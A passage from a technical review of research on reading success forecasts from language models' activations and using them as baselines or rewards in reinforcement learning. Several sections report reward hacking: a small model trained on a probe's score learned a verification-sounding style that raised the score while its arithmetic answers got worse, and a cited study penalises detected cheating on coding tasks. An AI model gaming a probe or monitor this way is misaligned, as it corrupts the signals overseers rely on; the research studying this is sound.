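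Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derived the same formula for single-response reasoning and tested its consequences on 256 answers by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 maths problems. A probe on the activations after the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to the 0.84 an earlier paper reported. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the same probe's AUROC within problems was 0.496, and it remained indistinguishable from chance up to token 512.

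Bulut then subtracted each problem's average activation and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe scored 0.556 after 32 tokens. The activations therefore contained some signal specific to the attempt, but it was small on average and concentrated in three problems. In two of these, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

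Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the study closest to the core version of the proposal, using probes to predict final success from activations during real coding runs. Within tasks, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one combination of layer and step was significant after correction for multiple tests, with an AUROC of 0.551. For Laguna, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far beat the best activation probe by 0.03 to 0.09 across tasks, but scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks. A feature that revealed the outcome produced an AUROC of 1, which shows that the method could detect a signal. The Laguna data were sufficient to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53.

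Predictors that use no activations also score higher across tasks than within them, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in coding runs by Llama-3 models:

| Predictor | All pairs | Same task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Agent's behaviour up to step 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Agent's behaviour up to step 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The negative result for coding agents covers only the first ten steps. Agents spend much of that time reading files, so there may be little to base a forecast on yet. The researchers also excluded Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory. Silva and colleagues, who collected the runs, report a median of 36,000 tokens for the whole collection, so the Laguna sample probably over-represents short runs. Forecasts made later in a run may well be better. In 63,657 runs by Llama-3 models, all at least ten steps long, the within-task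 AUROC of a behaviour-based predictor rose from 0.509 after step 1 to 0.598 after step 10.

The agent's strength also seems to matter. Across 17 models on a set of assistant tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model and of 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This may explain part of the contrast with the text simulations, where the agents had at most 8 billion parameters. The high scores in those simulations could partly reflect real information about individual runs, but nobody can tell how much until researchers report within-task scores.

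Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that, under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early would help only if the within-task AUROC after five steps reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold doesn't apply to step rewards, because a wrong decision to stop loses the run, whereas random errors in a reward average out over many runs. Systematic errors don't average out, and AUROC doesn't measure how much of the error is systematic.

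### Testing for the step that changed the outcome

Ranking runs of the same task correctly is necessary for credit assignment, but it isn't enough. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at step 20 and runs the tests at step 35. If the forecast drops only when the tests fail, the probe will rank this run correctly from step 35 onwards. But with purely local credit, the penalty will fall on the decision to run the tests instead of the mistake at step 20.

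A direct test would compare the change in the forecast at a step with the change in the agent's actual success rate, measured by continuing the run many times from before and after the step. If the success rate is near one half, it takes about 50 continuations from each point for a change of 0.2 at a single step to be two standard errors from zero. Averaging over many steps would require fewer continuations per step. None of these studies applied this test to forecasts of final success in long agent runs. Kaur and colleagues had suitable labels but scored the probes separately at each step and did not test whether the forecast changed at the right step.

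Even the success rate of continuations can mislead. Bulut showed that a sudden rise in this rate may only mean that the remaining work has begun to fit within the token limit. Bulut therefore compared each partial answer with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Across 178 combinations of a maths problem and a small model, only one contained a partial answer whose advantage over a fresh start met the study's criteria. Small samples also make the rate unreliable, since a state with a true success rate of 50% will produce at least three successes in four continuations 31% of the time. A test on agents would need to control for step limits and token budgets in the same way.

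Silva and colleagues come nearer to step-level evidence because their label is whether the current code passes its tests, which can change during a run. On SWE-Bench-Verified, the AUROC for Laguna was about 0.77 for predicting whether the current code passes and 0.55 for the code 25 steps later. On SWE-Bench-Pro, the other benchmark, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65. The researchers interpret above-chance scores for later code as evidence that the agent represents edits it has not yet made.

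Infrequent edits partly explain this result. Code keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run contains only two edits, so a forecast for 25 steps ahead is often about code that already exists. The curves flatten after about 25 steps, at roughly 0.52 and 0.60, as one would expect if the probe also recognised hard tasks. The steep fall before that is better evidence that the activations track the program, though these scores also mix different tasks.

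Finding the faulty step from the text alone is difficult too. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) asked models to name the failing step in runs from the Who&When benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra was right in 52% of the algorithm-generated cases and 36% of the hand-crafted ones, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 13% and 0%. The study also uses linear probes to look for the failing step in a model's activations, which may contain information that its answers do not reveal. Locating the failing step is closer to what a step reward requires than predicting the result of the whole run.

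### Calibration and transfer to new tasks

AUROC measures only the order of the forecasts, but a step reward also depends on their size. Forecasts are calibrated if they match the observed success rates, so that 70% of runs with a forecast of 0.7 succeed. Lugoloobi and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the probe's scores to probabilities on validation data. This can correct the overall level of the forecasts without making their changes between steps informative. For example, a probe that always returned the task's true success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecast would never change during a run.

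The overall error can hide this problem. On the assistant tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues first predicted each run's result from the other attempts at the same task, which gave a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.103. Adding the current run's behaviour barely changed the score. For step rewards, it would be useful to check whether, within a task, a 0.2 rise in the forecast goes with a 20-percentage-point rise in the success rate.

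Ruan et al. and Kaur et al. fitted a separate probe for each step, so the difference between the forecasts at two steps partly reflects the difference between the two probes. A single probe for all steps avoids this problem but must work on both early and late activations.

Evidence on transfer is limited. When Silva and colleagues applied their probes for code correctness to the other software benchmark, the best-layer AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.09, a fairly small loss. But both benchmarks consist of software tasks and were run with the same agent software. Ruan and colleagues refitted their probes in each environment, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from maths to code. Developers will therefore probably need to collect new labelled runs for each new kind of task.

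### Stored activations and a changing agent

Researchers can test whether an agent uses the information a probe detects by changing the activations and observing the agent's behaviour. Kaur and colleagues took the direction that separated success from failure and added it to their ScienceWorld agent's activations at step 3. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% from preference training. This is weak evidence that the direction affects behaviour, since it comes from one small intervention.

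A reward can be accurate even if the agent's decisions don't depend on the information the reward is based on. In that case, training could change how the activations represent that information without making the agent worse at its tasks.

All these studies tested probes on unchanged agents, so they cannot show how a probe behaves once training rewards the agent for a high forecast. Forecasting can become harder even without such training. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on maths problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of linear probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64, even with a new probe fitted for each level. A small non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so much of the information was still present but harder for a linear probe to use. In the comparison across 17 models, the failures of stronger agents were also harder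 to predict.

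## Training experiments that use the forecast as a baseline

The prediction studies suggest that probes can estimate fairly well how likely a model is to succeed at a task, which is all a baseline requires. POISE, the method of Choi and colleagues, uses such a forecast in training. With equal compute, it scored one to two points higher than two methods that take their baselines from the rewards of other responses. But the models answered each problem in a single response, and POISE gives every token of a response the same credit. The results therefore show that a forecast that takes little compute can reduce noise, but they do not test step rewards.

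### How POISE computes a baseline

GRPO needs several responses to the same problem to compute its average. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a critic, a second network that estimates the value V(s) and is often as large as the model itself. POISE replaces both the average and the critic with a linear probe. For the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the probe takes 5,123 numbers per response as input. These are the layer-19 activations averaged over the last ten tokens of the problem, the same layer's activations averaged over the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning, and three statistics of the model's uncertainty about the next token. The training software already has to process each finished response again to compute token probabilities, so it can store the activations without an extra pass through the model.

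Each update has five stages:

1. The model writes two independent responses to each of 256 problems, and an automatic checker scores them.
2. The probe reads the first response to a problem and returns the baseline for the second, and vice versa.
3. The software subtracts each response's baseline from its reward to get the advantage.
4. The software updates the model with these advantages, using PPO's rule for limiting the size of an update.
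5. The software refits the probe by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to the new responses and a store of recent ones. For each response, the target is the reward of the other response to the same problem.

For example, the probe might return 0.6 from response A and 0.7 from response B. If A is right and B is wrong, A's advantage is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 and B's is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. In the refit, the target is 0 for A's activations and 1 for B's.

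Using the other response's reward as the target teaches the probe to predict the right quantity, which is how likely a fresh attempt at the problem is to succeed. A probe fitted to each response's own reward would instead learn to judge whether that response is correct. The model's reasoning contains much more information about the chance of success than the problem statement does. On held-out problems, Choi and colleagues found that forecasts correlated with success rates at 0.82 when the probe read only the reasoning activations, and at 0.57 when it read only the problem's activations.

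Swapping baselines within a pair, which Choi and colleagues call a cross-rollout construction, keeps the update unbiased because neither baseline depends on the response it evaluates. For the same reason, the software computes the baselines before refitting the probe. Otherwise, A's reward would influence A's baseline.

Choi and colleagues also trained a version that breaks the rule by computing each response's baseline from that response's own activations. In a test with only mathematics problems, this version scored 40.7 on average, compared with 50.1 for POISE and 25.8 for the untrained model. The theory predicts a lower score, because when the probe detects that a response is correct, the resulting baseline cancels the reward for producing it.

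### More problems in each update

A reliable baseline from only two responses lets a batch contain more distinct problems. Choi and colleagues calculate the benefit for B responses in total, with m responses to each problem:

Cov(ĝ) = Σ_w / B + m · Σ_b / B

Here ĝ is the estimated update, and its covariance Cov(ĝ) measures its noise. Σ_w is the average noise among responses to the same problem, and Σ_b measures how much the ideal update differs from problem to problem. With 256 responses, one per problem, the noise is Σ_w/256 + Σ_b/256. With eight responses per problem, 256 responses cover only 32 problems, so the noise is Σ_w/256 + Σ_b/32, and the second term is eight times larger.

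The size of this effect depends on Σ_w and Σ_b. If Σ_w is 0.9 and Σ_b is 0.1 in some direction, eight responses per problem give 70% more variance than one, and a developer would need about 435 responses to bring the variance back to the same level. If Σ_w is 0.99 and Σ_b is 0.01, the increase is only 7%. The formula applies only when both cases use the same fixed baseline. In practice, a less accurate baseline increases Σ_w, so spreading responses over more problems helps only if the probe is accurate enough.

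Choi and colleagues checked the prediction on identical copies of a model, with the same number of responses and the same precomputed baselines. Their noise estimate was higher at every update with eight responses per problem, and the gap was wider when the batch mixed several subjects. For long agent runs, the benefit may be smaller relative to the total noise, because later chance events probably increase Σ_w more than Σ_b.

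### Results at equal compute

The main experiments used 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading. Choi and colleagues compared POISE with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards groups in which all responses receive the same reward, and with RLOO, which uses the other response's reward directly as the baseline. Each method had two days on four H100 GPUs for Qwen3-4B and six days on four for OLMo-3-7B. Choi and colleagues also trained both models with PPO and a full-size critic, with the same number of responses per update as the other methods. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks:

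| Method | Source of the baseline | Responses per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POISE | Probe on the other response | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |
| RLOO | Reward of the other response | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | Average reward of the group | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | Full-size critic | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |

The comparison with RLOO is the most informative because the two methods differ only in the baseline. On a problem that the model solves half the time, the advantage has a variance of 0.25 with an exact baseline. RLOO subtracts the other response's reward, which doubles the variance to 0.5 because that reward also has a variance of 0.25. Models trained with the probe's forecast as the baseline scored about 1.6 points higher than those trained with RLOO.

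POISE's lead over PPO is less convincing. On Qwen3-4B, it comes entirely from the two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.28 and PPO 13.50. On the other 15 benchmarks, PPO was ahead by about 0.2 points. On OLMo-3-7B, the whole lead comes from the two science benchmarks. In the mathematics test, the version with a full-size critic scored 49.3, 0.8 points below POISE. The probe seems to have done about as well as a critic, without the memory and computation needed to train one.

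The direct comparisons of forecasts also slightly overstate the probe's advantage. After fitting to 4,096 examples, the probe's forecasts correlated more closely with the true success rates than a critic's in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But the critic's input was only the problem, while the probe's also included a response. When Choi and colleagues trained a critic on all the responses collected during a training run, it was slightly more accurate than the probe.

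In mathematics training for an earlier version of the paper, the probe's baseline reduced noise moderately, removing about 30% of the variance in the rewards. POISE took about 36 hours to reach a level that DAPO reached in 49 on the same hardware. Much of the time saved came from not generating the groups that DAPO discards. Agent runs take longer to generate, so this could save even more time in agent training.

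The probe's error also changed little as the model trained. With regular refitting, it stayed between 0.28 and 0.33 while Qwen3-4B's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65. But training doesn't reward the model for inflating a forecast used as a baseline, so these results are limited evidence about whether a probe stays accurate when training rewards high forecasts.

### Value heads and critics

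Estimating values from a language model's own activations is an established practice. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, developers training models on human preferences with PPO often attach a value head, a small output layer that predicts future reward from the model's activations. A linear value head uses the same kind of formula as a linear probe, but training it may also change the network beneath it, which training a probe does not do.

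*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) found that performance on control tasks fell when the policy and the critic both updated a shared network, while blocking the critic's updates to the shared part kept training stable. Those experiments did not involve language models, but they suggest a reason to keep the readout separate, as POISE does. In agent tasks, *TRIAGE* (2026) includes a linear value head on the trained model as a comparison method and describes the added time relative to GRPO as negligible.

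A separate critic avoids the conflict, but Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that it essentially doubles the memory needed for training. It can also be hard to train. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, measures its critic by explained variance, the share of the variance in returns that the forecasts account for. In one set of runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39, meaning the critic's errors had 40 times the variance of the returns. Doubling the critic's learning rate relative to the agent's raised explained variance to +0.11. A probe has a practical advantage here because ridge regression has no learning rate to tune.

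### Critics in long agent tasks

Researchers are using critics in agent training again, partly because GRPO's groups are inconvenient when some runs take much longer than others. GRPO cannot use a finished run until the slowest run in its group ends, and by then the model may have changed. SAO, a method from Hou and colleagues, collects one run per task, trains on it as soon as it finishes, and takes the baseline from a critic.

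Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on software repair, with up to 300 turns per run. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 23.0% to 29.8% with SAO, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same update rule. Both used 128 runs per update. SAO's lead is 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it could partly be chance. The critic made a bigger difference on mathematics problems with a Python tool. When they replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition was 79.8% instead of 97.3%.

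The critic needed several adjustments to work this well. Hou and colleagues trained it extensively beforehand, updated it twice for every update of the agent and froze its attention layers. They also estimated a value at every token the agent wrote. AIME accuracy after 400 updates was 89.8% with these token values and 87.3% with a single value per step, read from the step's last token. The core version of the proposal also reads one forecast per step, so this result is relevant to it, although the test involved mathematics with tool calls and a trained critic.

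Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested when a critic is worth having, in more than 1,200 training runs. They describe the quality of an update by how closely its direction matches the ideal one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a batch of B runs, the expected match is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures the noise and c is the match that an unlimited batch would reach. Relying on a critic's forecasts in place of later rewards lowers ν, but errors in the forecasts also lower c. Take a critic with c = 0.9 and ν = 500, and a group average with c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 128 runs, the critic gives a match of 0.41 and the group average 0.25. With 8,192 runs, the critic gives 0.87 and the group average 0.90.

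In Wei and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic once batches reached about 1,000 responses. For terminal agents with up to 64 turns, PPO still led at 512 runs per update, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048. They conclude that critics are worth the extra computation mainly when the compute budget is small. Their agent results come from one training run per setting. Their critics also received information hidden from the agent, which a probe on the agent's activations would not have.

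POISE should not face the same trade-off, because its baseline reduces ν without lowering c. By the same formula, its advantage should shrink as batches grow, since there is less noise left to remove. Wei and colleagues also derive an upper limit on ν that grows in proportion to the number of actions in a run. A baseline that needs little compute is therefore promising for long agent tasks, where each additional run needs a lot.

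### Crediting single actions with a value head

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun et al., 2026) comes much closer to the core proposal than POISE does. Its method, FACTOR, reads a small value head on the agent's own activations before each action, and the head's training error does not update the agent's network. Each action's credit is the one-step difference in value, except that the run's ordinary baseline replaces the first value, so the credits add up to the run's usual advantage. An inaccurate value head does not change this sum but still divides it among the wrong actions.

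Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, with up to 50 turns per run. FACTOR scored 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 points higher than SERL, an earlier method that starts from one advantage for the whole run. Most of the improvement came from the action credits. Replacing them with a single advantage per run lowered the scores by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points. Shuffling the credits lowered the ScienceWorld score by 4.0 points, which is evidence that changes in the forecast often identified the right actions, something the studies of stored runs had not tested.

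To label data for FACTOR's value head, Ma and colleagues restored intermediate states and let the agent continue four times from each of two states. As a result, FACTOR used 3.5 times as many environment interactions as SERL, though only 1.25 times as much time. When they trained SERL for longer to match FACTOR's GPU-hours, it still scored 1.6 points lower on ALFWorld and 1.8 lower on WebShop. FACTOR might not keep this lead if both methods used the same number of environment steps. A probe fitted only to the final results of ordinary runs would avoid the extra interactions, but would have to learn from much noisier labels.

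## Training experiments that use a probe's score as the reward

A model can gain by raising a forecast that is used as its reward, but not one used only as a baseline. Two experiments in 2026 rewarded language models for high probe scores, with opposite results. In one, a small model raised its probe score on arithmetic puzzles almost to the maximum while its answers got worse. In the other, a larger model learned to correct and withdraw its own false claims. Both experiments provide useful evidence on when a rewarded probe stays accurate, but neither tested rewards for the steps of a long run, because each gave a single score to a whole response or correction.

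### An accurate probe for arithmetic puzzles

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a project report for a Stanford course, uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model's task is Countdown, a puzzle that gives three or four numbers and a target. The model reasons in text and then writes an equation that must use each number once and equal the target. A simple program, the verifier, gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one, and 0 for anything else.

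Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model, already fine-tuned on example solutions, for 100 updates on the verifier's scores. Its success rate on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the reasoning, just before the model writes its equation, to predict whether that equation would be correct. On 406 new problems the probe's AUROC was about 0.98. This is technically a success forecast, but the model has probably settled on an equation by the end of its reasoning, so the probe is closer to checking a finished answer than to predicting how an unfinished attempt will end.

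The probe could also tell correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem, with an average within-problem AUROC of 0.927. Probes on coding agents did barely better than chance in that comparison. When the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the probe picked one, accuracy rose 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. Generating new answers only until the probe scored one highly gave 67.5% accuracy, with an average of 6.3 answers per problem. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8.6 points when a probe picked from 16 answers.

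### Higher scores and worse answers

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the only reward and used the verifier only to record accuracy. They did two training runs of 100 updates each. One started from the verifier-trained model, whose responses they had used to fit the probe, and the other started from the earlier, fine-tuned model.

In the run from the verifier-trained model, score and accuracy stayed close for about 30 updates, and were then 0.55 and 0.53. By update 60, the score was 0.95 and accuracy was 0.39, so checking only the first 30 updates would have missed the divergence. In the run from the fine-tuned model, the two diverged immediately. Over the first 20 updates, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.86 and accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.19.

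| Starting model | Probe score during training | Verified accuracy during training | First answer correct in a later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-trained | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Fine-tuned only | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The report's headline losses of 25 and 22 points come from different columns of this table. The 25-point loss is the first row's fall during training, while the 22-point loss is the second row's fall in the later test. The first row's loss in the later test was 31 points.

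Yeung and Ramaswamy think the probe had partly learned to recognise a style of writing. They counted seven features of that style, including phrases such as "let me" and "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. Of the verifier-trained model's responses, 15% contained at least three of these features, and the count's correlation with correctness was 0.32. After the fine-tuned model was trained with the probe's score as the reward, all its responses contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and the target 25, this model wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

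This makes style a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect. The count compares two models trained from the same starting point with different rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the style was there before training. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not run the direct test of adding these phrases to wrong answers and measuring whether the score rises. The run that started from the verifier-trained model is harder to explain. That model began writing many equations in one response, but they come after the point where the probe reads, so they can't have raised the score directly.

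The model could also have raised its score by changing its activations. In every round, Yeung and Ramaswamy's software replaced the copy that supplied the activations with the latest version of the model, although they call that copy frozen. They don't report scoring the final responses with the original model, which would have shown how much of the increase came from the text alone.

### Why selection can work where training fails

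An AUROC of 0.98 applies to the responses that a model already tends to write. Suppose one response in 200 is wrong but scores close to 1. A set of 16 responses will contain such a response about 8% of the time, so picking the response with the highest score usually works. But training on the score makes these wrong responses more common with every update.

Several systems use internal signals only to select among a model's outputs, not to train the model. *HSRM* (2026), for instance, uses a model's hidden states to rank finished solutions to reasoning problems. Selection is a weaker form of optimisation than training because it can choose only among responses the model has already produced, but it can also fail. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of a robot control model, researchers used internal features to choose among candidate actions. The chosen actions scored much higher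 than random ones, but the robot's success rate did not improve.

The kind of error a probe makes seems to matter more than the number of errors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model on coding problems and penalised it whenever a probe or another language model detected cheating. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated detectors that made random errors worked at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy. Unlike random errors, systematic errors follow a pattern that the model can learn to exploit.

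### Steering before and after training

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the model used the information that the probe reads. They took 97 partial responses, added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning, and let the model write its answer. For comparison, they repeated this with a random direction of the same size. They did both at three strengths, before and after the run that started from the verifier-trained model. The table shows accuracy with the probe's direction minus accuracy with a random one, in percentage points.

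| Direction and model | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's direction, before training on the probe | −7.2 | +2.1 | −3.1 |
| Probe's direction, after | +4.1 | +8.3 | −5.2 |
| Another direction related to correctness, after | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

They conclude that training turned a direction that only carried information into one that partly controls the model's answers, but there is too little data to support this. The largest of the three results is an 8.3-point difference in accuracy between steering with the probe's direction and steering with a random one, which is only about 1.4 standard errors with 97 responses. At that steering strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction, 23.7% with no steering and 17.0% with the random direction, so most of the difference arose because the random direction lowered accuracy.

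### Combining the probe with the verifier

Two other designs kept the verifier in the reward. In one, the reward was the product of the two scores:

reward = verifier score × probe score

A wrong answer can then earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. The product still favours style among correct answers, since one with a probe score of 0.9 earns almost twice as much as one with 0.5. A correct answer with a probe score of 0.05 even earns less than a wrong one with a score of 1.

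In the other design, the model wrote eight responses to each problem, and the software ignored the four with the lowest probe scores. The verifier alone determined the reward for the other four. A high probe score didn't increase the reward for a wrong answer, because the software kept the answer and the verifier marked it wrong.

Both runs began with the fine-tuned model and used the same number of updates and the same settings as training on the verifier alone. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested the results on 500 problems with 16 responses each:

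| Training reward | First answer correct | Last answer correct | Answers per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 58.3% | 60.7% | 1.83 |
| Verifier × probe | 61.1% | 61.7% | 2.32 |
| Verifier, on the four responses the probe ranked highest | 59.8% | not given | 0.91 |

(The verifier-trained model scores 58.3% here and 55.0% in the earlier table, so the figures in the two tables are not directly comparable.)

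Neither run collapsed, but there is little evidence that the probe helped. With one response per problem, neither the product's gain of 2.8 points on first answers (p of about 0.18) nor the selector's gain of 1.5 points was significant. Counting all 8,000 responses as independent makes the product's gain look highly significant, but the 16 responses to each problem are not independent. The selector's clearest effect was on the number of answers per response, which averaged 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as a habit of committing early, but it also means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer.

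These designs could work for agents, since an agent's outcome reward can replace the verifier. But both score a run as a whole, so they would not identify which steps helped. Yeung and Ramaswamy also recommend using the probe as a baseline, as POISE does, but they did not test this.

They conclude from all these results that, as a general rule, the less directly the probe's score drives training, the better the outcome. They call this a matter of "gradient access", but the probe's score entered the update only as a number, and no gradient passed through the probe. The rule fits their runs, but it is based on one task, one small model and apparently a single run of each design, and a probe's score drove most of the reward in the other experiment too.

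### RLFR: rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, applied the idea to false factual claims in *Features as Rewards* (2026). Their method is RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards). A program can check an equation, but checking a claim about history or medicine takes a web search and some judgement, which is expensive to repeat millions of times. A probe that predicts the result of the check would be much cheaper.

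The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, with 12 billion parameters. Its task was to write long, detailed answers to factual questions. An average answer contained about 64 checkable claims, of which 17 or 18 were false. Training worked as follows:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. One probe locates the checkable claims, and another estimates whether each is false.
3. In a separate prompt, the model sees a flagged claim and decides whether to maintain, correct or retract it. It then writes a short continuation that does so.
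4. A further probe grades the continuation. There is one for corrections and one for retractions.
5. The software converts the grade into a reward and updates the model.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model supplied the activations for all of these probes. The probes that grade continuations are small attention networks that read the whole text, not just one token. To label their training data, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, grade about 660,000 corrections and retractions that the model wrote before this training. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, but 69% of the retractions were right.

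Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as the probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings of legibility and substance, but under the detailed rules these ratings work more like gates. An unreadable continuation earns −0.2, and one that is vague or does something other than what the model said it would do earns 0. A continuation that passes these checks earns the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions earn less than corrections, and an additional term lowers their reward when they make up more than 40% of the total. None of the checks tests whether a correction is true, so that information came only from the probes.

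### What the 58% reduction consists of

Before training, the model correctly fixed or retracted 17% of the false claims that the probes flagged. After 360 updates, it did so for 52%, averaged over three training runs. Gemini graded these results, so the increase is not just a higher probe score. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' labels, so its grading would not reveal errors that the probes had learned from it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of its labels by hand.

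The headline figure is a 58% reduction in false claims. It applies to a complete system in which the probes also run after training, the model inserts its corrections into the answer as it writes, and a probe picks the best of 32 versions of each correction. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points come from inserting corrections into the answer, after which the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it.
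- 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

Much of the reduction in false claims doesn't depend on the rewards. The untrained model reduced false claims by about 31% when it used the same probes and inserted its own corrections. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, attributes 24.9 points of that to the effect of inserted corrections on later text. The paper's detailed results imply that the trained model, using a single version of each correction, reduced false claims by about 57%. Training on the probes' scores therefore accounts for roughly 26 points, and picking among 32 versions of each correction adds only one or two. Fine-tuning the model on the graded corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning, gave a 39% reduction in a single run.

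As a side effect, the reward taught the model to give up true claims. The probes mistakenly flag about one true claim per answer. The untrained model stood by its claim in 37% of these cases, but the trained model almost never did. Maintaining a claim always earned 0, so the model learned to correct or retract whatever the probes flagged. The 58% figure already includes the resulting errors, which come more from the reward's design than from the probes.

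Other abilities changed little. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims as before (63.4 per answer, down from 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point, except for a two-point fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Cost, and the probes after training

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 updates. They estimate that getting the same number of grades from Gemini would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the 660,000 graded examples used to build the probes, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price per search. Including them makes the first training run about 13 times cheaper than using Gemini, rather than 90 times. The full saving applies to later runs that reuse the probes.

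The probes still worked on the trained model. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. In all three training runs, the share of flagged false claims that the model handled correctly differed by less than one percentage point between the two. This comparison tests the probes' choices and does not directly measure representation drift.

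Picking by probe score became less useful after training. It raised the share of false claims handled correctly from 17% to 31% before training, but only from 52% to 55% afterward, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what the probes reward. The picking procedure also follows the majority choice between correcting and retracting, which complicates the comparison.

The experiment showed that 360 updates of this training left the information readable, and that changing the text to mislead the probes was not an easier way to earn reward than writing better corrections. It does not support Goodfire's broader conclusion that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations." The experiment did not compare the two, because with a frozen reader, changing the model's own representations could not by itself raise the reward.

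### Which differences explain the results

The two experiments differ in almost every respect, and neither was designed to explain the other.

| Difference | Countdown | RLFR | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and model | Arithmetic puzzles, 0.5 billion parameters | Correcting claims, 12 billion parameters | No |
| Probe | Linear, reads one token | Attention network, reads the whole correction | No |
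| Reader | Reloaded from the current model | Frozen original model | No |
| Extra reward terms | None in the runs that collapsed | Quality checks, caps and a limit on retractions | Partly, in Countdown |
| Easy honest solution | No | Yes, retracting the claim | Not in either study |

Only the extra reward terms have been tested directly. In Countdown, multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's score prevented the collapse. This doesn't show that RLFR needed its quality checks, because the verifier checks whether an answer is correct, while RLFR's checks cover only clarity and specificity. Prasad and colleagues did not train a version of RLFR without those checks.

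The frozen reader probably isn't the whole explanation, because the stylistic phrases in Countdown were in the text, where a frozen copy would have read them too. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) reports another success with a frozen reader. Its probe detects reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer, and a response with too much of it loses its verifier reward. On coding problems, the share of responses the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate language model, which did not see the probe's scores, judged 73% of responses free of such padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training. The final model solved four fewer problems than the model from ordinary training (18.3% against 21.4%). Like RLFR, this method combined a frozen reader with other checks, and each condition had only one training run, so the experiment doesn't show which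 part of the method mattered.

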